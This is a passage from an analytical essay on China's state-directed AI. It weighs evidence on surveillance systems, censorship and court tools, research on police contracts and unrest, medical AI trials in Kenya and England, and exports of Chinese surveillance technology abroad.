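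Critics can point out that a handful of officials, without a court order or any new technology, stopped more than a thousand people from travelling. Defenders can reply that the authorities admitted the abuse and punished those responsible within weeks. Both points are fair, but the depositors were ordinary savers with strong public sympathy, and their complaints had spread widely online, so someone with an unpopular cause might not get an investigation. The officials were also punished for misusing the health code, and this did not establish a right to protest. When depositors gathered in Zhengzhou that July, security men dispersed them by force.

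### One supplier for clinics, courts and prisons

Many village clinics use iFlytek's diagnostic assistant. ASPI found that the company also supplies technology for mass surveillance, policing, courts and prisons. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, had installed its language model, Spark.

A health bureau that buys the assistant therefore does business with a group that also helps run the police state. Some people will object to that on principle. The connection is still much weaker than Pudong's shared video, because a company can sell to hospitals and police without passing patients' records between them. But engineers, revenue and software can still move between parts of the business.

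### Cameras and headbands in the classroom

In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou installed cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds. The software recorded whether they were reading, writing, listening or slumped on the desk, and labelled their expressions with emotions such as happiness, anger and sadness. The following year, a primary school in Jinhua, in the same province, had pupils wear headbands that were supposed to measure concentration from electrical signals in the brain. After an outcry online, the local education bureau stopped the headbands, and the education ministry promised to restrict facial recognition in schools.

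Good teachers have always watched for pupils who are lost, but a camera records pupils continuously, and a school could use that record to rank them or judge their teachers. The technology may also be wrong, because a child who frowns may be angry or just thinking hard. ASPI describes a prison in Guangzhou that used similar technology at roll call to identify inmates who looked angry, so that a psychologist could intervene.

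Limits on data sharing would not stop this product from monitoring students, because monitoring is its purpose. A school that doesn't want monitoring has to buy a different product, such as practice software that records students' answers without tracking their faces.

### How police contracts help to build civilian AI

Facial recognition software learns from huge numbers of faces filmed from different angles, and the police have more of this footage than anyone else. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tests whether companies that work for the Chinese police go on to build more products for private customers such as shops.

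The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and counted the software that each company registered with the industry ministry. Any police contract brings money and connections, so comparing companies with and without one would not isolate the effect of data. The researchers therefore grouped the contracts by the number of high-resolution cameras per resident in the place that issued them, and counted places above the median as data-rich. They then compared how much companies' software output rose after a first contract from a data-rich place and after one from elsewhere.

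Companies with a data-rich contract released about two more commercial products over the next three years than companies with a data-poor one. The gap in output between the two groups had not been widening before the contract. The companies with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and moving data, which suggests that they had learned to handle large datasets.

The researchers did not see what data companies received, so they used the number of cameras as a proxy. Cheng and Lim's point that contracts restrict what companies may do with government data is a serious objection. A partial answer is that a company might keep an algorithm it trained on police video even if it could not keep the video. Places with many cameras may also differ in other ways, although the researchers checked several, including access to capital and local business opportunities. The program that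 sorted products by type of customer had a median accuracy of 72 percent, so some of the "commercial" products may have been for government.

### Unrest and the purchase of facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used much of the same data to study protest. It counted 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 from a database of news reports and compared them with purchases by local police and other security bodies.

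Purchases of facial recognition rose in the quarter after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Unrest might also be more common in places that were about to buy the technology anyway, so a separate estimate used only differences in unrest that depended on the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people at home. That estimate was higher, between 0.35 and 0.38. This is fairly good evidence that unrest leads to purchases. It applies mainly to places with serious unrest, because one standard deviation is about 18 episodes in a quarter, while the average was 2.4.

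When the weather favoured protest, places that had already bought more facial recognition had less unrest than others. A one-standard-deviation increase in these purchases reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, and by about half when the police had also bought more cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local governments.

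This second result is less secure. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a city buys is not random, and a city that buys a lot may be suppressing protest in other ways too. In two of the four versions of the analysis, the result is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Censors might also have kept more protests out of the news in cities with more AI. The researchers think this unlikely, because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

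Companies also gained: two years after a first security contract from a place with recent unrest, they had released about ten more software products, or 49 percent more, including products for private customers. *AI-tocracy* calls these contracts "politically motivated", but acknowledges that the motive is inferred from their timing. It does not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. The companies in *AI-tocracy* released an average of 2.4 commercial products a quarter, or 28 in three years. If the companies in the data study are comparable, the two extra products reported there would be a gain of about 7 percent.

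### Why the accounts are hard to separate

Suppose a camera network costs a city 100 million yuan a year. Better traffic is worth 70 million to residents, and the police would pay 50 million for the footage. Neither use covers the cost alone, so the city builds the network only if it can have both. Reporting a traffic benefit of 70 million and treating surveillance as a separate matter would be misleading, because residents wouldn't get better traffic without the surveillance. If better traffic were worth 120 million, the city could have built the network without the police. Giving them access would then be a separate decision that needed its own justification.

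Real accounts rarely allow this test. Even Beraja and colleagues could not fully separate the two uses, because they counted contracts from smart-city and urban management offices as "public security", and some of those contracts may have been mainly for traffic. The same pool of companies also sold AI to public hospitals, schools and banks. If an algorithm trained on police video later helps a hospital check patients in, part of the hospital's benefit comes from surveillance, but nobody will record it as such.

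### Whether surveillance replaces welfare

Surveillance may also affect how much a government spends on its people. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) describes two ways authoritarian leaders can prevent protest. They can keep most people content with welfare and public services, or they can arrest the few who are likely to organise protests. Arrests are cheaper, but only if leaders know whom to arrest. Better surveillance gives them that information, so repression should become more targeted and spending on the public should grow more slowly.

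To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that reached Chinese counties at different times. Its first phase, finished in some places by 2005, connected population databases with identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. A local official told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted police in the petitioner's home area, who sent officers to stop the trip. A later phase added street cameras.

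Xu compared changes in counties that had the system with changes in counties that did not:

- **Police, prosecutors and courts:** spending rose by 11.6 percent more in counties with the first phase. Two other methods gave 6.9 and 3.6 percent.
- **Political prisoners:** counties with the new cameras detained 0.095 more people a year, where the average was 0.13.
- **Welfare and farming:** in counties with the first phase, spending grew by about 31 million yuan less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. There was no clear difference in education spending.
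- **Public services:** counties with cameras had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected. The numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not clearly change.

The finding on political prisoners is the strongest. Before the largest wave of cameras, detentions had followed almost the same path in both groups of counties, and past arrests did not predict which counties got cameras. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. The effect is small in absolute terms, at about one extra recorded detention per county every ten years, or some 60 a year across the 660 pilot counties. Human rights groups supplied the names, so the true number is probably higher. The gap had closed by 2017, either because the police had already arrested most of the activists or because the rest had learned to hide.

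The spending results need more caution. Xu identified the places that finished the first phase early from a list of about 40 prefectures that the police ministry had praised for excellent work. Police forces in those prefectures may have been ambitious ones whose budgets would have grown anyway, which is the same problem as with pilot sites. The spending data also stop in 2007, only two years after the first phase. A bigger police budget could pay for fighting ordinary crime as well as for pursuing dissidents.

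The evidence on public goods is the weakest. Part of this evidence is grain harvests, which Xu uses as a proxy for government support for farmers. Counties with new street cameras produced 4.7 percent less grain than expected, but the reason may be that they were losing fields to housing faster than other counties. Xu also stresses that welfare still grew, but more slowly.

A causal reading is reasonable for arrests, plausible for police budgets and doubtful for public goods. Golden Shield was a police system that mostly predated modern AI, so the study cannot show that AI in a clinic has the same effect. If Xu is right about welfare, though, no evaluation of an AI project would record the loss, because it consists of hospital beds that a county did not add.

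### The platform in Xinjiang

The most coercive system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police have used in Xinjiang, the homeland of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs in north-western China. According to earlier research summarised in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), the platform links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and constantly checks for behaviour that the authorities regard as a sign of instability. Police sometimes act on its predictions even when these are uncertain.

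Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, obtained the platform's police app and took it apart in 2019. It found that the app directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding the front door. ASPI adds that errors in early versions wrongly classed some people as high risk or confused them with others, while police had orders to follow the system without question. Someone the system wrongly flagged could therefore be detained with nobody able to correct the mistake.

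The police built this platform for their own use, but some of the data came from everyday services. Human Rights Watch also reported that the authorities collected DNA and blood types from residents during free medical check-ups. The check-ups may have found real illnesses, but they also helped to build a police database.

In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects this and says that its policies are a response to terrorism and that the camps provide vocational training. Deadly attacks had occurred in the region, but they cannot justify detaining people over their electricity use.

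Xinjiang is an extreme case, and most Chinese cities have nothing like it. Treating it as typical of Chinese AI would be as mistaken as treating the best examples as typical. But it shows what the state is willing to do with such data when it sees a whole population as a threat and no court or newspaper can stop it.

### Language models in censorship, policing and courts

ASPI concentrates on changes between 2023 and 2025, when Chinese authorities and companies began to add language models to these older systems.

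Censorship is the most advanced use. A national standard from 2025 requires developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, many of them political. ASPI tested Chinese models with 200 sensitive images and found that they censor pictures as well as text. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also sell AI censorship tools to smaller companies, which are legally required to police their own platforms. ASPI reviewed more than 100 job advertisements and found that companies still hire human censors for the political and cultural judgement that software lacks.

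Baidu and ByteDance also make the chatbots that researchers have tested on patients and pupils in China. Censorship probably matters little to someone asking about asthma or fractions, but a pupil who asks a chatbot about modern Chinese history will get state-approved answers.

The state is also developing models that can monitor text, speech and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. According to ASPI, commercial models handle these languages too poorly for this, and companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets, so the government pays for the work. The state bears most of the responsibility for these models if it deserves most of the credit for the satellite lessons it designed and funded.

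Many police forces announced in 2025 that they had connected DeepSeek's models to their systems. The police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, described using such a platform to analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. American models can also help people build surveillance tools. Hussain cites a report from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which in February 2025 banned accounts that it traced to China. The users had been using its models to debug code for a tool to find human rights protests on social media and pass the results to the Chinese authorities.

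In 2022, China's top court told all courts to have a competent AI system by 2025, but insisted that judges would still make the rulings. The best-documented example is Shanghai's 206 System, which iFlytek developed and the city launched in 2019. It links the records of police, prosecutors and courts, and checks whether the evidence in a case is complete. In a country with a backlog of cases and too few trained lawyers, such a system could prevent some wrongful convictions.

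The 206 System also assesses how dangerous a suspect is, to help officials decide on arrest or bail. Two academics who had access to the system found that it used more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose the data behind it, how it worked or how accurate it was, so a defence lawyer could hardly challenge the score. ASPI expects the system to reproduce old biases because it was trained on past cases. This is likely, but nobody has published a comparison of scores by ethnic group that would confirm it.

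ASPI's evidence comes largely from procurement notices, company documents and official announcements. These show what the authorities want and buy more reliably than they show how well it works. Police forces and their suppliers boast, as hospitals do, and the account of the 17-minute arrest in Hangzhou comes from the police's own newspaper. A supplier's claim to predict crime warrants as much caution as Xinhua's figures on village doctors. ASPI thinks the use of generative AI in city platforms is still at an early stage.

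### Safety and public support

Many people in China would count safety as a benefit of surveillance. The police ministry reported that DNA and facial comparison helped a 2021 campaign find more than 11,000 missing or abducted children, some after decades. That count does not measure how much AI contributed, because a DNA match can identify a lost child without it.

Evidence on cameras and crime is better outside China. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies, mostly from Britain and the United States, and found that crime fell by about 13 percent in places with cameras, with some of the clearest effects in car parks. Chinese cameras may well reduce crime as much, or more if facial recognition makes arrest more likely. But that gain would have to come from ordinary policing and would not depend on using the same cameras to follow petitioners.

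Surveys also find considerable support for surveillance. In a 2021 online survey by Genia Kostka and colleagues, 67 percent of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition, compared with 48 percent of Americans and 38 percent of Germans. Some respondents may have been careful about what they said, but it would be patronising to assume that they were all afraid or misinformed. But support seems to depend on the purpose. In survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, support fell when respondents learned that the state used such tools for mass monitoring and to target particular people, particularly support for intrusive measures such as monitoring phones.

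People may also tolerate digital surveillance because they hardly notice it. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) ran an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital surveillance did less damage than human informers to trust between people and to the government's legitimacy, but both discouraged students from taking part in civic life, so surveillance can do harm even when approval is high.

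### What the law restrains

China has fairly strict privacy rules for companies. Its Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, and people have sued businesses that collect their facial data. In 2021 a court ordered a wildlife park in Hangzhou to delete the facial data of Guo Bing, a law lecturer who had sued it.

Specific rules on facial recognition followed in June 2025. Organisations may not make it the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. They may not install it in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms. Those that hold the facial data of 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities. These rules protect people from shops, landlords and employers, and defenders of the Chinese approach can reasonably cite them as a public benefit. The United States has no comparable national law.

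The state has much more freedom. The 2021 law covers public bodies, but lets them handle personal data without consent when their legal duties require it. They need not inform people if that would interfere with those duties. If a public body breaks the law, the usual remedy is an order from its superiors to correct the violation. The 2025 rules allow facial recognition in public places for public security. They also exempt research and algorithm training, so they do little to restrict the flow of police data into commercial products, a process that Beraja and colleagues describe.

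### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies use many of the same tools. Hussain notes that US immigration officers have used facial recognition to search driving licence databases for undocumented immigrants. This is clearly reuse, since people gave their photographs in order to drive. American police have arrested a Black man after a false match, and British police have had high rates of false alarms in live use. ASPI reports that Brazilian courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs, and that two Malaysian states use AI to recommend sentences.

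ASPI argues that such harms in democracies usually come from neglect, while in China they are deliberate. The search of driving licences was also deliberate, so intent distinguishes the two less clearly than ASPI suggests. The response to objections may be a better test. Xu recalls that Congress restricted the government's collection of phone records in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed secret American surveillance programmes. Google ended its work on a military project to analyse drone images after its staff protested. Public anger over the headbands and the health codes had results in China too, but in both cases higher officials agreed that their juniors had gone too far. It is much harder to think of a case in which a Chinese court or newspaper stopped a surveillance programme that the leadership wanted.

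### Clinics compared with cameras

Civilian systems differ greatly in how useful they are to the police. City platforms, health codes and classroom cameras all have documented uses for control. The only documented link between the police and the diagnostic assistant in village clinics is its supplier, iFlytek, which has also done work for the police. That is not evidence that the police can read patients' records.

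The stroke software is further removed from policing, because its patients are already in hospital and using it does not require finding or following anyone. It would work just as well if China switched off the platform in Xinjiang. Weighing the two against each other may make sense in judging a government, but it is a poor way to judge the software.

Medical data still need protection, as the check-ups in Xinjiang show. A tool that reads one scan and keeps nothing carries little risk, but one that draws on a whole county's records carries more, because those records can reveal a pregnancy, a psychiatric illness or where someone was on a particular day. Midu county already logs every time its doctors use the AI. It could also log every request from outside the health service for patients' records, and let an independent auditor publish the total.

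## Whether the benefits need state direction and would carry over to other countries

China's stroke software doesn't depend on China's surveillance system, so another country might hope to have the software without the surveillance. Whether it can depends on whether similar benefits arise where no government directs AI as China's does, and whether a result from a Chinese hospital would hold in a different health system. These questions are separate, because a country could do well with AI under its own arrangements and still find that a Chinese tool works less well than expected in its clinics.

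### A trial in Nairobi's private clinics

Kenya offers a good test of medical AI with little state direction. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Kenyan and British researchers ran the trial with staff from Penda and from its sponsor, the international health charity PATH. The authorities permitted the research, but Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the software was outside its remit.

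Patients at these clinics mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI assistant and 51 to work without it. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officer's notes during the consultation. It showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one, and officers could ignore its warnings.

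The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with the same problem unresolved, unexpectedly needed emergency or more advanced care, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. Staff who did not know which group a patient was in made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and a panel of independent doctors judged the cases.

Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the 4,654 in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

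The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups worked in different places. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23 percent of the AI group's patients but 9 percent of the other group's. If failures were more common at clinics like that, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If real, that would be a worthwhile gain, since only about 20 in 1,000 patients had a failure.

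The evidence on the quality of care is clearer. When the panel reviewed 2,000 consultations, officers with AI were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Their patients also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The AI model cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Much of the advice had little chance to help because officers did not fully act on it. The panel examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92 percent of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it completely in only 20 percent of cases, and the panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

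So private clinics can adopt medical AI, test it rigorously and improve parts of their care without a national plan. But the trial did not establish that patients recovered better, so it can't show whether the health gains claimed for China would arise without state direction. Penda already audits its staff and gives them feedback, which left less room for AI to improve care than there would be in an ordinary rural clinic.

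### How often these tools help patients anywhere

Two reviews from October 2026 suggest that the Kenyan result is fairly typical. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026), by three doctors at a Beijing hospital, found ten studies of AI that clinicians had used with real patients. Some of the tools helped doctors find disease. In one large trial, AI that read heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weak heart from 1.6 to 2.1 percent of patients.

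Only two of the ten studies were trials that measured outcomes such as symptoms or daily functioning, and neither found a benefit. Children whose doctors had an AI asthma tool had about as many attacks as other children. In a trial of physiotherapy for muscle and joint pain, 60 percent of patients in the AI group had a worthwhile improvement in functioning, compared with 70 percent of those given usual care.

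*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 studies, all from North America and Europe, and describes the effects on patients as limited and inconsistent. The tools worked best on narrow tasks with a clear next step, such as deciding who needs a heart scan. Industry helped fund five of the studies. None recorded how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overruled it, a factor that mattered a great deal in Kenya.

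The two reviews share four studies, so they do not independently confirm each other. They also stop in 2025, before the Kenyan results, and most of the tools they cover are much older than today's language models. Jain and colleagues found several systems in Chinese primary care but excluded them because the systems followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

Patient-level benefits from AI in primary care are therefore hard to find under any political system, so critics can't fairly single out China for the lack of good evidence from its village clinics. A government that copies the Chinese programme also should not assume that its village clinics will repeat the success of the stroke trial, which took place in hospitals.

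### England's stroke programme

State direction of AI also happens in democracies. England's National Health Service (NHS), a public system that answers to an elected government, has promoted AI for stroke in much the way a Chinese ministry might. It paid to install software from a private company, Brainomix, at 26 hospitals. The software analyzes brain scans and helps doctors find patients who need a thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through a blood vessel by a specialist. Many hospitals can't perform the procedure and have to send patients elsewhere quickly.

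*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues) compared these 26 hospitals with the 81 others in England that admit stroke patients. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3 to 4.6 percent at the 26 hospitals and from 1.6 to 2.6 percent at the others. The rise was 1.3 percentage points larger at the 26 hospitals, or 13 more patients in every 1,000.

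By the end of that comparison, 69 percent of the other hospitals had adopted stroke AI on their own. The study therefore mostly compares planned with unplanned adoption, making it one of the few pieces of evidence on state direction itself. Hospitals in the planned programme did better, and Nagaratnam and colleagues suggest that introducing the software systematically across whole networks may have helped. But the 26 hospitals were not randomly selected, and they were already performing more thrombectomies before getting the software.

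At the 26 hospitals, the study also compared patients whose scans the AI had reviewed with patients whose scans it had not. This less reliable comparison suggests that AI doubled the odds of getting clot-dissolving drugs. Yet the hospitals' overall use of those drugs fell after the software arrived, much as it did elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were already good candidates for treatment. This could also explain part of the 64 minutes that AI seemed to save on transfers.

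Evidence on recovery is thin. At discharge, 47.1 percent of patients with an AI review had little or no disability, compared with 45.6 percent of those without one. (The paper's count for the second group works out at 54 percent, and is probably the number who did not recover this well.) In both groups, 10.5 percent died in hospital. Four of the authors work for Brainomix, although others did the analysis.

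Democratic governments also exaggerate. NHS England announced in *'Life-changing' AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) that around 15,000 patients had "directly benefitted" from having their scans reviewed. That figure measures usage, like Yunnan's count of diagnostic suggestions. At most a quarter of those patients had a thrombectomy or clot-dissolving drugs. The NHS had also put AI into every stroke centre by summer 2024, more than a year before the study came out.

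China's stroke trial is the better study because it was randomised and measured a health outcome. England provides evidence that a government without one-party rule can pay for medical AI, spread it through public hospitals and publish a critical comparison. No study has compared the same tool with and without Chinese-style direction, so nobody knows how much such direction adds.

### What the Chinese results depended on

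A result from China is most likely to hold in a country that shares the conditions behind it. Five conditions seem to matter most:

| Condition in China | Where it matters | Could another country match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large public hospitals | Stroke software | Often, and a large private chain may do as well |
| Cheap, routine scans | Stroke software, cancer detection | Only where scanners are already common |
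| Centralised health records | Midu county's diagnostic AI | Yes, but it takes years where clinics use paper |
| Weak limits on data use | Training new systems | Yes, by changing the law, at a cost to privacy |
| Poor care to begin with | Village clinics | Many poor countries already have this problem |

Public ownership may matter less than having one organisation in charge. Penda could put the same assistant into 16 clinics because they shared a records system. That would be harder in a country with hundreds of small, unconnected private clinics.

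The number of scans a country performs is a stricter limit. The Ningbo hospital found one early pancreatic cancer for every 13,000 scans. At that rate, a country that performs 20,000 such scans a year could expect to find one or two early cancers, and would still need surgeons to operate on those patients.

Centralised data doesn't require weak privacy protection, though the two often go together in China. England's stroke registry collects records from every hospital without asking each patient for consent. The law allows this for a national audit, the records don't carry patients' names, and an independent group decides which researchers may see them. In Kenya, the clinics removed names and identity numbers before the AI model processed any notes. A country that buys a finished tool also needs fewer records than the developer did, but it still needs some local data to check that the tool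 works on its own patients.

AI has more room to improve care where care is poor to begin with. In England, its apparent effect on thrombectomy was larger at hospitals without specialists than at specialist centres. But the hospitals without specialists could benefit only because they could send patients to a specialist centre. Software that correctly identifies a stroke is of little use where patients can't reach a surgeon in time.

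The hospitals without AI were already following guidelines closely, so poor care is a weak explanation for the Chinese stroke result. But several of the physicians who rated the study by Zhang and colleagues for the McMaster service questioned how far it would transfer to other settings. One called its impact "in the US or a better-resourced healthcare setting" an open question. Another thought most hospitals treating stroke probably have the gap in care that the trial highlighted, but was unsure how well the work would transfer.

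Simple arithmetic supports some of the doubt. The number of patients a hospital must treat to avoid one new stroke, heart attack or vascular death is

1 ÷ (usual risk × relative reduction in risk)

In the Chinese trial, the usual three-month risk was 3.9 percent and the software reduced it by about 26 percent, so doctors would need to use it with roughly 100 patients to prevent one event. Where the usual risk is 2 percent, the same relative reduction would require about 190 patients. If doctors there already do most of what the software recommends, the reduction would also be smaller and the number of patients higher still.

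It is also uncertain whether the benefits would carry over to poorer countries. Mu and colleagues point out that the farming and herding areas of northern China have scattered populations, few health workers and weak digital networks, as do parts of Central Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. But they also note large differences in funding and government capacity, and plan to investigate whether their findings apply abroad. Writers who recommend China's approach to the whole Global South should be as careful.

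### City Brain in Kuala Lumpur

Other countries have already adopted some Chinese systems. Kuala Lumpur was the first city outside China to adopt Alibaba's City Brain, and began with 382 camera feeds and 281 junctions, according to ITU's *Kuala Lumpur to build ‘City Brain’ with Alibaba Cloud*. The city government supplied the video and traffic-light data, OpenGov Asia reported, and a Malaysian state agency managed the project.

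When the project launched in 2018, the agency's chief executive said there was no estimate yet of its effect on traffic, Malaysiakini reported. Officials nevertheless expected to extend the system to other parts of Malaysia after the pilot, and The Star's *Kuala Lumpur set to become smart city next year* (2019) predicted that the capital would be a smart city by 2020.

*Kuala Lumpur Smart Mobility* (Guo and Leong, 2025) reports the most impressive figures: the average commute fell from 35 to 27 minutes, and emergency services arrived in 11 minutes instead of 18. These figures cover City Brain together with an older traffic information system and the SMART Tunnel, a road tunnel that also carries floodwater and opened in 2007. Guo and Leong drew on government reports and technical notes, and did not compare Kuala Lumpur with a similar city that lacked City Brain. Traffic may well have improved,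 but City Brain's share of the improvement is unknown. As in Hangzhou, there seems to be no independent evaluation.

The stated purpose of the system in Kuala Lumpur was traffic management, and none of these accounts describes police using it to follow people. Malaysia apparently bought a public service whose value nobody has properly measured. The cameras could serve other purposes later, so the city would need its own rules on who may see the video.

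### The trade in facial recognition

Other exports, such as facial recognition, are more worrying. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected data on 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. For "smart city" systems, China had 158 deals and Germany had 124.

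Chinese suppliers made more deals with the average autocracy or weak democracy than with the average mature democracy (2.2 compared with 1.6), while American suppliers made fewer (0.8 compared with 2.4). Mature democracies bought more of this technology overall, with about 18 deals each compared with 8.5, but autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI relative to other advanced technology.

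Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest, but they did not buy more of other advanced Chinese technology in those years. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. Beraja and colleagues found the same link between unrest and purchases inside China. Imports by the less democratic countries also coincided with a decline in their political institutions, though a government that is already becoming more repressive might simply buy more cameras. The researchers found no erosion of elections when mature democracies imported the same technology.

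The study counts deals but does not track what buyers did with the equipment. It infers a risk of repression from the type of government and the timing of the deals. Information on many of the deals came from company announcements, and a small contract counts as much as a large one. American companies might not disclose sales to dictators, but the results were similar when the researchers excluded American exports.

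There is some direct evidence of misuse. Beraja and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. The dataset also includes a Huawei "safe city" system in Laos, a type of product that can help police catch criminals but also track critics. Importing governments have probably often bought a service and a means of surveillance together, but nobody has measured how often they used the systems for each purpose. Some exports carry much less risk. For example, the Chinese weather-warning system that state media say more than 50 countries use seems hard to use for persecution.

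### What may be worth copying anyway

Defenders of the Chinese approach can argue that its freely downloadable AI models, fast rollout, and attention to poor regions are sensible bets for a poor country even while the evidence is weak. They don't need to prove that every programme works to make that argument.

Open-weight models give a health ministry more control because it can download them and run them on its own computers. It can then keep patients' records in the country and go on using a version it has tested. Penda's assistant depended on OpenAI, and if the company withdrew GPT-4o, the clinics would have to find a replacement and ideally test it. Tran explains that leaving a supplier can be costly because a public service may have to rewrite its software, move its data and retrain its staff. An open-weight model reduces this dependence but doesn't end it, since the ministry may still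 need foreign chips and updates. Releasing open-weight models also doesn't require state direction. DeepSeek was a private company without state investment when it released R1.

The argument for speed is that delay also harms patients, especially where village doctors are often wrong. England made much the same choice to move quickly with its stroke software.

A government can introduce a tool quickly and still test it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good per clinic each year and a 40 percent chance of doing 5 units of harm. The expected gain is 4 units a year (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5). A ministry that installs it everywhere for ten years, without ever finding out whether it works, can expect 40 units per clinic. If the ministry instead installs it in a randomly chosen half of the clinics for two years, then extends it to all of them if it helps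 and scraps it if it doesn't, it can expect 52. The first two years bring an average of 4 units per clinic, and the next eight bring 48 (0.6 × 10 × 8). Installing the tool everywhere at once is better than doing nothing, but testing it during the rollout is better still. The advantage would shrink if the trial were expensive or its results were unclear, as they were in the Kenya trial.

The strongest argument for state direction is that it can give priority to poor regions. Companies have little reason to start in a remote village. The Kenyan trial took place in a city, where a private network can find enough paying patients, and the studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed all came from rich countries. The Chinese state chose to send satellite lessons to poorer counties first, and rural pupils seem to have benefited.

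Any government with a budget for schools and clinics can set the same priority, whatever its political system. It would also have to give villagers a way to report mistakes, because people with only one clinic can't go elsewhere when its software gives bad advice.
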